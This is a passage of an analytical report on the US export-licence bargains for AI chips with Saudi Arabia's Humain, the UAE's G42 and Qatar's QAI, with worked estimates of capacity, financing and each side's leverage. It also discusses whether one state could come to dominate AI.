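Humain takes most of the risk in its contract with Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing for open-weight models. The two companies announced a 250-megawatt Saudi data center in the second half of 2026. According to Techstrong.it, Humain supplies about 120,000 chips, Together AI sells access to them, and Humain gets a share of the revenue. Humain planned to deliver the first 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the rest in 2027. The deal would roughly triple Together AI's data-center capacity. Its chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, has pointed to local resistance and building moratoriums in the United States, so the Saudi offer of land and power would help the company with a real shortage.

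Together AI expects the partnership to bring in over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year. That is about $4.75 per chip for every hour of the year, nearly twice the $2.50 rental price assumed in the energy example earlier. Together AI can charge more than a company that only rents out chips because it also runs the models for its customers, but the projection still depends on the chips staying busy and prices holding. At $60,000 per installed chip, Humain would spend about $7.2 billion. The companies have not published how they will split the revenue, but if Humain received half of the projected amount, it would need almost three years to earn that back, before paying for power and buildings.

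Under Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia, 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems (Nvidia's generation after Blackwell) due from mid-2027 would go to an American client that Humain has not named. That is about 15,000 chips at the plan's ratio of chips to megawatts. An American client should make a licence easier to get, since BIS worries most about Chinese users. But this part of the plan still depends on final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

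The terms with Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, look more like an ordinary lease. Nebius would take up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, the industrial district of Neom, a city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. DataVolt, which develops data centers, will own and operate the site. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Nebius is expected to install its own Nvidia-based systems there. Humain and DataVolt would therefore pay only for the buildings, cooling and power equipment, which would cost roughly $700 million for 50 megawatts at the earlier estimates. Nebius would bear the cost of the chips' depreciation and would presumably need BIS approval for them.

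AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and the network-equipment maker Cisco are partners in a joint venture with Humain, so they stand to gain from the data centers as well as from selling the hardware. Amazon, by contrast, plans to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips itself in a dedicated zone in Riyadh, according to Humain's November 2025 announcement, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*. Amazon is also opening a general cloud region in the kingdom. Months after Iranian drones hit its sites in the UAE and Bahrain, it told The National that the region was still on track to open by the end of 2026.

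In *HUMAIN and xAI partner to build next generation AI compute power*, the companies announced a deal to deploy Grok across Saudi government and business as well as build computing capacity in the kingdom. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI three months later, making it xAI's supplier, customer and shareholder. If Saudi ministries come to depend on Grok, an American order could cut off their access, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

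### Running capacity and targets

Only one of these projects was reported to be running by late 2026. AMD's MI355X chips, linked by Cisco equipment, now serve Humain's customers, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure*. The companies did not say how large the project is.

| Project | Capacity | Who supplies the chips | Status in late 2026 |
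|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco, first systems | Not published | Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco | Running |
| Nvidia Blackwell systems | 14 MW | Humain | Installation due to start in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Together AI | 250 MW | Humain | First 7,000 chips due by November 2026, the rest in 2027 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin systems | 70 MW | Humain | Planned from mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
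| AMD and Cisco, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco | Planned from the second half of 2027 |
| Nebius at Oxagon | Up to 50 MW | Nebius | Preliminary agreement, from late 2027 |
| Amazon's zone in Riyadh | Up to 150,000 chips | Amazon | Plan announced in November 2025 |

The licence gives a rough upper limit on what Humain can run with its own chips. If it covers every maker's chips, as the word "equivalent" suggests, the 35,000 allowed would draw about 80 megawatts. Humain expects its sites in Riyadh and Dammam to reach 250 megawatts by early 2027, which would take about 109,000 chips, or three times the licensed number. The Together AI contract alone needs more than three times the licensed number. Humain must therefore be counting on new licences, on tenants who bring their own chips, or on power connections that don't yet have chips.

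The later targets are much further from anything under contract. Chief executive Tareq Amin has said that Humain is aiming for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, and the company wants 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. If every project in the table opened in full during 2027, and Amazon's chips drew 2.3 kilowatts each, the total would be about 1 gigawatt. The xAI plans and tenants that Humain hasn't announced would have to supply the other 700 megawatts within the year, in a region with about 1 gigawatt of data centers operating today. The 1.7-gigawatt target looks out of reach if it means working computers, though it is more plausible if it includes sites that only have a power connection.

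### Who pays for Humain

Techstrong.it puts the cost of the 6-gigawatt plan at $77 billion, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the earlier estimate for buildings, cooling and power equipment alone, so the $77 billion probably excludes the chips, which would add about $160 billion.

Most of the known money so far comes from the Saudi state. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain on November 1, 2026, and PIF kept 51 percent. According to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing AI, computing and digital assets. The cash would build about 65 megawatts at $40 billion per gigawatt.

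Eight days later Humain signed $667 million in loans with Infra, the kingdom's national infrastructure fund. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the loans will go toward chips for about 25 megawatts and grid works for up to 1 gigawatt. At the earlier prices, the chips alone would cost about $650 million, so Humain will need other money for much of the grid work.

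Jesse Marks, the analyst quoted earlier on digital embassies, gave two interpretations of Aramco's purchase of a stake in Humain in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Saudi Arabia may be bringing its energy, finance and technology companies together to build one AI industry, with Aramco as a reliable customer. Or Humain may be struggling to attract private money, in which case the purchase only moves the risk from one state-controlled institution to another. The second interpretation fits the financing record better, because every large sum disclosed for Humain itself has come from PIF, Aramco or Infra. But Humain would need state backing at this stage even if private lenders were keen.

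Humain now wants to rely less on its shareholders. It plans to sign customers first and then borrow against their contracts. Many data-center developers raise money this way, but lenders will look closely at how binding the contracts are. The Nebius agreement is only preliminary, and Together AI's payments depend on its revenue. Amin is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data-center fund, which still needs regulatory approval, and a separate fund would pay for chips.

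The war makes this harder. Marks thinks it has lengthened the wait for a profitable AI industry. By late October the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, had attacked Riyadh's airport, and the kingdom had postponed an investment forum, according to The National. The Saudi government was already running budget deficits before the war. It may still be able to afford Humain, which is small beside its other projects. But it needs outside investors for its own data centers, so it will find it difficult to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States as well.

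### Humain's promise about Huawei

Humain has publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Bloomberg's sources said the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE include terms against passing technology to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the conditions attached to the chips.

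Humain gave up little by making the promise. G42 had to replace systems it already used and sell investments, whereas Humain was six months old and American companies were offering it better chips than Huawei could. As reported, Humain's promise also covers only purchases, so it doesn't clearly apply to equipment that might arrive with the computing assets Aramco is contributing.

Huawei still does business in the kingdom. It opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, cites Huawei's web page for the service. In July 2026 a headline on the business site Sharikat Mubasher reported a partnership between Huawei and Elm, a Saudi digital-services company. PIF owns most of both Elm and Humain. A web page and a headline are thin evidence, and they don't show how much Saudi data or government work Huawei handles. But they suggest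 that the Saudi promise, like G42's, binds one company but not its sister companies.

This is a limited problem for the United States, because Huawei's cloud region gives Huawei no access to Humain's chips. Humain's plan to export computing through resellers such as Together AI, which serves more than a million developers, is a greater concern. The November 2026 rule requires someone to know whether a Saudi data center's customers include Chinese companies, and Humain will depend on Together AI for much of that information.

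### Qatar's agreement

On November 23, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the third bargain. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's state AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies run in Qatar.

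At 2.3 kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need about 690 megawatts, and QAI's 100,000 would need about 230. The 2025 approvals counted chips in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the GB300, but the Qatar announcement refers only to "advanced chips". If Qatar buys Nvidia's newest systems, its 100,000 chips will have far more computing power than 100,000 GB300s.

It is hard to identify what Qatar is offering in return. The department referred to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion that Trump announced in May 2025. That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, and the department's phrase "including direct investment" implies that the total counts other things too. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* describes a partnership that encourages investment in both directions, but it relies on the Qatari news agency's account, which gave no sums,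 sites or dates.

Qatar has also moved closer to the United States on supply chains. In January 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chips and critical minerals, and on November 15 it signed a declaration under which members work together to protect sensitive technology. The chip agreement, which followed eight days later, requires controls on physical and remote access and checks on customers' identities, with BIS monitoring compliance. The department described the requirements in more detail than it had for G42 and Humain, but again did not publish the text.

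The Wall Street Journal compares the 300,000 chips with the 35,000 each that the US government approved for Saudi Arabia and the UAE in 2025. Those approvals covered only the Gulf companies' own purchases, so it is fairer to compare them with QAI's 100,000. Even that comparison makes the UAE look worse off than it is, because G42 has had no published limit since July 2026.

### The three agreements side by side

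| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | G42's break with Chinese suppliers; $1.4 trillion pledge; matching American data centers; military help against Iran | Pledge of almost $1 trillion; arms purchases; Humain's promise not to buy from Huawei | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion; cooperation on supply chains |
| Chips allowed for the state's company | 35,000 GB300-equivalent in 2025; no published limit since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300-equivalent | Up to 100,000 |
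| Chips allowed for American operators | No published limit for eight listed companies | No published total | Up to 200,000 |
| Who operates them | American companies for most of the planned campus; G42 for its own share | Humain and its partners; Amazon for its own zone | American companies for up to two-thirds; QAI for the rest |
| Legal form | Country group A:5, with a list of recipients that need no licence | Country group D:4; licence for each sale | Country group D:4; licences promised in a government agreement |
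| Expiry | April 6, 2027 for G42 and Core42, unless BIS gives notice; none for agencies and American companies | None published | End of 2028 |

The UAE's terms are the best of the three, but G42's advantage lasts the shortest time. If BIS lets G42's status lapse in April 2027, the company will be applying for licences again while QAI still has more than a year and a half of its allowance left.

Saudi Arabia has the weakest published position. This matters more for Humain, whose largest contract depends on chips that BIS has not publicly approved, than for American tenants, who have a good chance of getting licences.

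### Why the UAE got better legal terms

The UAE's part in the war with Iran, added to the defence rank it already held, best explains why the July 2026 rule reclassified it but left Saudi Arabia and Qatar in D:4. General closeness to the American military doesn't explain the difference, since Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement and won approval for F-35s eight months before the rule, and Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, a law firm's note on the rule, observes that the UAE's old classification treated a close security partner, on paper, as a serious diversion risk, which could also be said of the Saudi and Qatari classifications today.

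The UAE differed in that it was a Major Defense Partner and had also bombed Iran. The designation alone had not moved the UAE out of Country Group D:4 in the 17 months before the war, though it might have been enough eventually, as it was for India.

In a press release quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, BIS said the status also reflects the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. G42 began cutting its Chinese ties two years before Humain began promising to avoid them, but in November 2025 it got no more chips than Humain. The July rule then approved G42 and Core42 by name, while other Emirati companies must apply through a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls undefined. QAI, a newcomer, was promised almost three times the amount in G42's first approval. Promises about China seem to be a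 condition for getting any chips, but a poor guide to how many a country gets or on what legal terms.

Timing explains the chip numbers better than it explains the legal form. The UAE had a framework agreement six months before Saudi Arabia and 18 months before Qatar, so its officials had more time to press for a permanent change. Later agreements have also been more generous with chips, perhaps because supply grew and US officials became used to approving them. But Qatar signed four months after the July rule and got a fixed allowance rather than the UAE's legal status, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the difference.

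Personal ties are the hardest explanation to test because all three governments have them. Sheikh Tahnoon backed the purchase of nearly half of World Liberty Financial, PIF put $2 billion into Jared Kushner's firm, and Qatar gave the US government a Boeing 747 for Trump's use as president. Only the Emirati money went into a company that paid the president directly, and only the UAE got standing status. With three countries, that is weak evidence that personal ties made the difference, and the war fits the same pattern.

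Personal ties could still have made officials more willing to reward the UAE when the war gave them a reason. Just Security argued in August 2026 that it was unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls. The UAE had already bombed Iran by then, and BIS published no new Emirati commitment in exchange for the rule.

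## Leverage: what each side can withhold

By the time BIS gave the UAE better legal terms in July 2026, the UAE had already given up Huawei's equipment, pledged its money and fought Iran. What either government can still demand of the other depends on leverage, the ability to harm the other side by withholding something it needs.

Leverage is easy to confuse with influence. A state has influence when officials or managers listen to it because they like it, trust it or hope for favours. MGX's shares in Anthropic may give it influence there, but little leverage, because MGX has nothing that Anthropic would badly miss. A deal can also benefit both sides without giving them equal leverage. If Nvidia could sell the chips meant for G42 to another buyer next week, while G42 would need years to find another seller, both would gain from the sale but only G42 would have much reason to fear losing it.

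### Hold-up, hostages and hubs

Economists call the simplest kind of squeeze the hold-up problem. Someone pays for an asset that is worth much more to one partner than to anyone else, and that partner then uses this to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) analysed it as the capture of a "quasi-rent", the part of an asset's earnings its owner would lose by turning to the next-best customer. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) called it "hold-up".

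Suppose an Emirati company spends $14 billion on the buildings, cooling and power equipment for a 1-gigawatt site, and an American cloud company agrees to rent it for $1.6 billion a year. The next-best offer is $600 million a year. Once the site is finished, the tenant can demand a lower rent, and the owner does better to accept anything above $600 million than to lose the tenant. The tenant could cut its rent by up to $1 billion a year this way, although the owner would never have built the site for the lower rent. A long contract helps protect the owner if a court will enforce it. A merger can too, because a company has little reason to force down the rent it pays its own subsidiary.

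In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how host governments gain leverage over foreign companies. A company gets generous terms at first because it brings money and skills that the host country lacks. Once it has built mines or wells that it cannot move, the host raises taxes, adds conditions and may finally take the property. This model is called the obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) call it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

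Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine the network around the two parties. Companies gain by connecting where others already do, so payments and data concentrate in a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

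Using a network hub to monitor other countries or cut them off requires laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub's operator. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, and exclude countries from it. The United States could monitor the internet but not cut countries off from it, because it had no institutions that could make companies do so.

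The United States can withhold AI chips by refusing export licences, and the licence requirement applies to every American chipmaker. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (October 2025) reported that G42 was building ties with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as alternatives to Nvidia. Those ties protect G42 from a shortage at Nvidia, but all three companies are American and subject to the same export controls.

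In February 2026, G42 also proposed a tracking system that would give American officials what Helberg, the State Department official who praised it, called a "common operating picture" of G42's clusters, according to Combs. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a foreign data center's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers, as National Law Review explains. BIS could therefore learn a good deal from an American exporter's files about who rents computing in Abu Dhabi.

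The Gulf has no comparable hub in AI. Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory applies to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a shared network, and capital and electricity both nearly fit that description.

### Do data centers follow the pattern of oil?

An oil company cannot remove its wells, so a government that seizes a field can sell the oil to many refiners for as long as the field produces, which may be decades.

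A government that seized the 1-gigawatt site in the earlier worked example would get about $26 billion of chips, which would lose most of their value within about five years. It could keep them running for a while with its own or hired engineers. But the American operator would withdraw its staff, models and software support, and BIS would not license replacements. Companies that rented the seized chips would risk being added to the Entity List. The buildings and power plants last much longer, but in Abu Dhabi those are mostly Emirati-owned already.

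Vernon's shift of power to the host is therefore brief. The host gains power when the chips arrive and loses it as they age, because it needs its supplier again every few years. An oil company, by contrast, needed its host more each year it stayed.

The host can still charge an operator more between chip deliveries. After an American company installed $26 billion of chips, the UAE could raise the company's electricity price from 4 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would cost the company about $880 million a year, but it would keep the site running because the chips earn about $9.5 billion a year. However, it would probably buy no more chips for Abu Dhabi, and other companies would notice the price increase.

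Vernon's model also applies with the United States as the host. American courts and regulators have power over Core42's chips in New York, MGX's share of Aligned and the American data centers that the UAE must back under the campus deal, just as Emirati ones have power over Microsoft's chips in the UAE. Each side has a reason not to seize the other's property first, though the UAE probably has more to lose.

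In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare companies' sales of "sovereign AI" with the twentieth-century struggle over Middle Eastern oil. They concede that oil companies came to buy something in the host's ground, while AI companies present themselves as sellers. This difference also matters in law. A 1962 United Nations resolution declared that peoples have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and governments used this principle to defend nationalisation. It gives the UAE a claim to its gas and land, but not to chips that Nvidia designs and has made in Taiwan.

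The comparison is more useful for the period after nationalisation. Yew and colleagues write that oil-producing countries stayed dependent on foreign expertise, partly because local workers had mostly learned to run particular suppliers' machines while engineering and research stayed abroad. They see the same risk in Nvidia's training programmes and software. NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for building models, is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per GPU per year. That is 7.5 percent of the $60,000 assumed earlier for an installed chip, and would total about $158 million a year for 35,000 chips. A buyer could avoid the fee by using other tools, so it is more a cost of staying with Nvidia than a means of control.

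One proposal is to measure how much technology is transferred, as Aramco did after nationalisation by scoring its suppliers on training, research and wages inside Saudi Arabia. An AI version would measure whether local engineers learn skills that work with any maker's chips. Those skills could be a lasting gain for the Gulf, because engineers who have learned to train models at Core42 or Humain would keep them if the chips stopped coming.

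### What Washington can withhold

| Threat | Cost to the other side | Cost to whoever carries it out | How credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: no new chips for G42 or Humain | High within two or three years | Low while other buyers want the chips | High |
| US: no new chips for American operators in the Gulf | High | High for Microsoft, OpenAI and others | Low without a crisis |
| US: no access to closed American models | High within days | Lost sales and trust | Moderate |
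| US: no military protection | Very high in wartime | Risk to bases and oil supplies | Low |
| Gulf: no new investment | Low | Low | High |
| Gulf: no new power or sites | Low at today's capacity | High, because data centers are the aim | Low |
| Gulf: a return to Chinese suppliers | Moderate | Very high for frontier work | Low for training, higher for ordinary cloud services |
| Gulf: no bases or help against Iran | High | Very high | Low during the war |

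Washington's threats are most credible when only one Gulf company would suffer. In 2025 BIS reportedly licensed chips for American customers in the UAE while G42 was still waiting, so the delay did not hurt American companies. A ban on all chips for the UAE would also hurt OpenAI and Oracle. But the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that it will sometimes accept harm to American companies, at least for a few weeks.

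The United States has already used this leverage to obtain investment. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that its licences for chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia required the buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on it at home. At $60,000 per installed chip, the matching investment would be about $2.1 billion for each company's 35,000 chips. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia accepted a condition that its published terms do not mention.

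The Commerce Department then considered applying something similar worldwide. A draft rule from February 2026 would have sped up approval for orders of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more in one country would have had to obtain assurances from its government and invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft without explanation, and an official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. Many buyers outside the Gulf would have resented the terms, and fewer have Gulf-sized funds to meet them.

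Washington has also not made some demands that it could. In 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed asking the Gulf states to restrict investment in Chinese chip and AI companies and to replace Chinese cloud services in government. Aramco's venture arm had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024. The UAE's government-services platform, TAMM, relied on Tencent's cloud, and the Saudi government was using Huawei's cloud to help build a data platform. Neither demand appears in the terms the governments have published since. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that the Emirati funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China.

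### What the Gulf can withhold

The Gulf states can stop investing, but leading AI developers can now raise money elsewhere. EnterpriseAM argues instead that Emirati stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give the Trump administration a strong incentive to keep chips flowing while AI supports the American stock market. A public sale by a well-known investor could unsettle the market when investors are nervous. But MGX probably owns only about 1 percent of Anthropic, and dumping its holdings would lower their price.

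The region's small data center capacity weakens the threat to withhold power and sites. If the UAE expelled every American data center tomorrow, particular companies would suffer, but the effect on the industry would be small. The threat would be much stronger at the full 5 gigawatts, so this leverage depends on the United States continuing to send chips.

American cloud companies can leave the Gulf more easily than Gulf companies can leave American suppliers. Amazon's customers showed after Iran's strikes that leaving the Gulf is possible, while no other region offers Gulf companies chips that the United States does not control. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees "a genuine lock-in effect" between the big American cloud companies and the Gulf, but the American companies are not locked in under Farrell and Newman's stricter definition, which requires a network so established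 that no single participant can change it.

The lock-in is stronger where American companies have signed long contracts and Emirati customers have built their software around Microsoft's or Oracle's cloud. Both sides would then lose money by separating, which makes a complete break unlikely, as Soliman says. Washington could still delay the next shipment or ask for more.

The Gulf's strongest leverage may lie outside AI. The United States has bases in the region and needs oil to move through the Strait of Hormuz. The UAE could hurt Washington badly by refusing to help in the next campaign against Iran, but it also depends on American air defence against Iran. The export-control lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady told EnterpriseAM that outsiders do not know "what are all the linkages" between the agreements, so chips may already be tied to bases in ways the published texts do not show.

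### How far Huawei could replace Nvidia

Chinese suppliers are the Gulf's best-known alternative, and their value depends on what Huawei can make and export. Lawfare judged in 2025 that American controls on chipmaking tools limited the number and quality of Chinese chips. EnterpriseAM wrote in autumn 2026 that no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

By the makers' specifications, Huawei's best chip in 2025 had about a third of the processing power of a Blackwell. Huawei made roughly 400,000 chips that year. If all of them had been its best model, they would have equalled about 130,000 Blackwells, or about a quarter of the 500,000 a year that the UAE was then negotiating for. Supplying them all to the UAE would have left none for China.

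Replacing the 35,000 chips in G42's first licence would have been easier. It would have taken about 105,000 of Huawei's best chips, which Beijing could have spared if it had wanted a foothold in the Gulf badly enough. Weaker chips need more electricity, but that would matter less in Abu Dhabi than almost anywhere else. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but so has Chinese demand.

Engineers would also have to rewrite or adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and a cluster of 100,000 weaker chips is harder to run reliably. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, so a buyer would also risk penalties.

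A full return to Huawei is therefore a weak threat from any Gulf company that wants to train frontier models. A partial return is more credible. Governments could run ordinary services on Chinese clouds, as some already do, and run Chinese open-weight models on Huawei chips to answer users' questions. American companies would lose customers, and the Gulf would keep its best chips if Washington tolerated the arrangement.

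### G42's deadline

G42's licence-free status is due to lapse in April 2027. BIS has not explained why it wrote a clause about G42 becoming an American company, but EnterpriseAM suggests three possible reasons. The Trump administration may have wanted a way out in case AI technology reached China, something to trade at renewal (for example, against the $1.4 trillion pledge), or American ownership of a company that could dominate AI in the region.

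| Reading | What would win renewal | What G42 should do |
|---|---|---|
| An exit | Evidence that no chips or computing went to China | Open its records to outside inspectors |
| Something to trade | New investment or another concession | Hold some payments back until the spring |
| American ownership | A large share sale | Negotiate over voting rights and customer data |

The ownership reading is the weakest, because the rule lets G42 apply for renewal if it stays Emirati. The other two readings better fit the term's short length, which Mondaq counts as 270 days. A series of such terms would let Washington check G42's conduct and ask for something new each time. Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring. In her view, the vagueness about what an American company is will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

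G42 can also reduce the deadline's effect by ordering early, because it will not have to return chips that arrive before April if the status lapses. But chips lose value if they sit in storage until the building is finished.

If the status did lapse, G42 would have to apply for licences again, which is slow but not a ban. In the earlier worked example, a 1-gigawatt site gained about $250 million for each month it opened sooner. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are a fifth of that size, so a six-month delay in filling them with chips would cost about $300 million. That figure overstates the threat, because OpenAI, Oracle and Emirati ministries could still import chips under their own approvals.

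Becoming American looks like a large concession for G42 compared with a few hundred million dollars. Semafor attributes G42's secure data centers partly to the CLOUD Act, the 2018 American law on data that American companies store abroad. As a non-American company, G42 could offer itself to foreign governments as a supplier outside the reach of that law and its Chinese counterparts.

Encryption would preserve only part of that offer. If a customer held the only keys, an American G42 could hand over only encrypted files. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an operator that controls the machines may be able to read it then. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory during processing, which reduces the exposure but requires customers to trust the chipmaker instead.

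G42's ownership structure also affects both its data protection and its access to chips. 东方财富网's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese report of the September talks, mentions a new American entity as an alternative to selling a majority of G42. An American subsidiary that bought chips while its Emirati parent kept the customers' data would probably protect the data best, but it is also the arrangement least likely to satisfy BIS, which usually judges a company by its ultimate parent. A majority sale would satisfy BIS more easily but expose more of the data. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) described a sale of only some shares, which would change neither G42's ultimate parent nor the exposure of the data.

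G42 can promise only partial independence from the United States, because it moved its own data platform to Microsoft's cloud and buys its chips under American licences. A foreign ministry that fears American warrants might still distinguish a supplier that uses American equipment from one that is an American company.

EnterpriseAM counts Microsoft and Silver Lake, a private equity firm, as G42's allies in Washington, because both own shares in it and have an interest in its supply of chips. Microsoft's interest is less straightforward than Silver Lake's, because Microsoft has its own licence-free status in the UAE and could win some of the customers G42 lost. Their support will help G42 if officials are undecided, but it would help less if BIS found evidence of diversion, or if the new Democratic committee chairmen made the renewal part of their investigation of World Liberty Financial.

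The status will most likely be extended, perhaps for another fixed term and in return for something. Neither side would gain much if it lapsed, but Washington would lose less.

### When the supplier keeps its word

No court can make the United States keep sending chips, so the Gulf has to rely on the United States finding the deal worth keeping. A simple condition describes when it will. Let v be the United States' yearly gain from the deal and u its yearly gain without it. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next year compared with this year, and let g be its one-time gain from breaking the deal.

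By breaking the deal, the supplier gets g once and loses v − u this year and every year after. Next year's loss counts d times as much as this year's, the following year's d² times, and so on. The total is

(v − u)(1 + d + d² + …) = (v − u)/(1 − d)

so the supplier honours the deal while

(v − u)/(1 − d) ≥ g

With the illustrative numbers v − u = 2, d = 0.9 and g = 12, the left side is 2/0.1 = 20, which is more than 12, so the supplier keeps its word. The table changes one number at a time.

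| Illustrative case | v − u | d | g | Value of keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.9 | 12 | 20 | Honours |
| Other buyers want the same chips | 1 | 0.9 | 12 | 10 | Breaks |
| Officials care less about later years | 2 | 0.8 | 12 | 10 | Breaks |
| The Gulf has built sites nobody else will rent | 2 | 0.9 | 25 | 20 | Breaks |

The Gulf states face a hold-up problem. The more they spend on data centers and power plants that are useless without American chips, the more Washington can demand from them by threatening to stop the supply.

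The condition does not include past payments. G42 has already removed its Huawei equipment, and Aryam has already paid for its share of World Liberty. Neither gives an American official a reason to approve a shipment in 2028, unless it makes him expect more of the same. Investment that arrives year by year, alongside the chips, raises v, so the matching clause in the campus deal is better in this respect than a large upfront payment. This fits the economics of unenforceable investment, which predicts that such deals start small and grow, with the prospect of later business protecting what each side has already put in.

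The same arithmetic applies to the Gulf's promise to keep Chinese users out, except that cheating may go unnoticed. Suppose G42 could gain 12 by secretly renting chips to a Chinese developer, but would lose a deal worth 20 if Washington found out. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is 10, so G42 would come out ahead by cheating. Above 60 percent, the expected loss exceeds the gain. Monitoring is therefore central to the bargain, and G42 may benefit from accepting inspection because a buyer that cannot cheat in secret is safer to supply.

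The condition assumes that the Gulf would end the deal after a breach, which is doubtful at present. If Washington withheld a year's chips and then offered them again at a higher price, G42 would probably pay, because it could not get equally good chips elsewhere. The United States would then lose much less than 20 by breaking its word. Better Chinese chips would make a Gulf threat to leave more believable and so give Washington more reason to honour the deal, even if G42 never bought any.

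## What the bargain is worth if one state dominates AI

Washington has a reason to keep its promises to the Gulf states as long as they could buy from China instead. They would lose that protection if China fell too far behind to catch up. One state dominates AI when its lead is so large that no other can match it in the time that matters, which for G42 or Humain is how long they could manage with older models while a rival supplier caught up.

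By this measure the United States leads but does not dominate. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the gap between American and Chinese models closed significantly in the year to mid-2026, and that the two countries together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. If Washington cut off G42 now, the company could run a Chinese open-weight model that is worse than the best American ones but good enough for most customers. If the United States dominated, G42 would have no such substitute, because American models could do things no others could, such as finding security holes that the rest miss.

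In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage" that would allow "complete world domination". A state could dominate AI without that much power. It would only have to keep its best models to itself, which would be enough to cause problems for the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

### How a lead could become dominance

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether the leading country could reach Bostrom's position by economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, calls the answer speculative. Its argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, along with robots that can do the physical part. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, so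 growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose the United States starts at $30 trillion a year and the UAE and Saudi Arabia together at $1.6 trillion, with no trade or copying between them. By the time American output has grown tenfold, Gulf output has grown by 5 percent. The American economy has gone from 19 times the size of the Gulf pair to almost 180 times.

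In practice, countries trade with and copy each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world, trading together, would outgrow it. Forethought therefore thinks a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It thinks a country could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

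Copying is the bigger obstacle. To prevent it, the leader would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad and keep out spies and hackers. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell abroad. Forethought thinks the most likely way around this is for the United States and its allies to extend today's chip export controls and outgrow authoritarian countries together.

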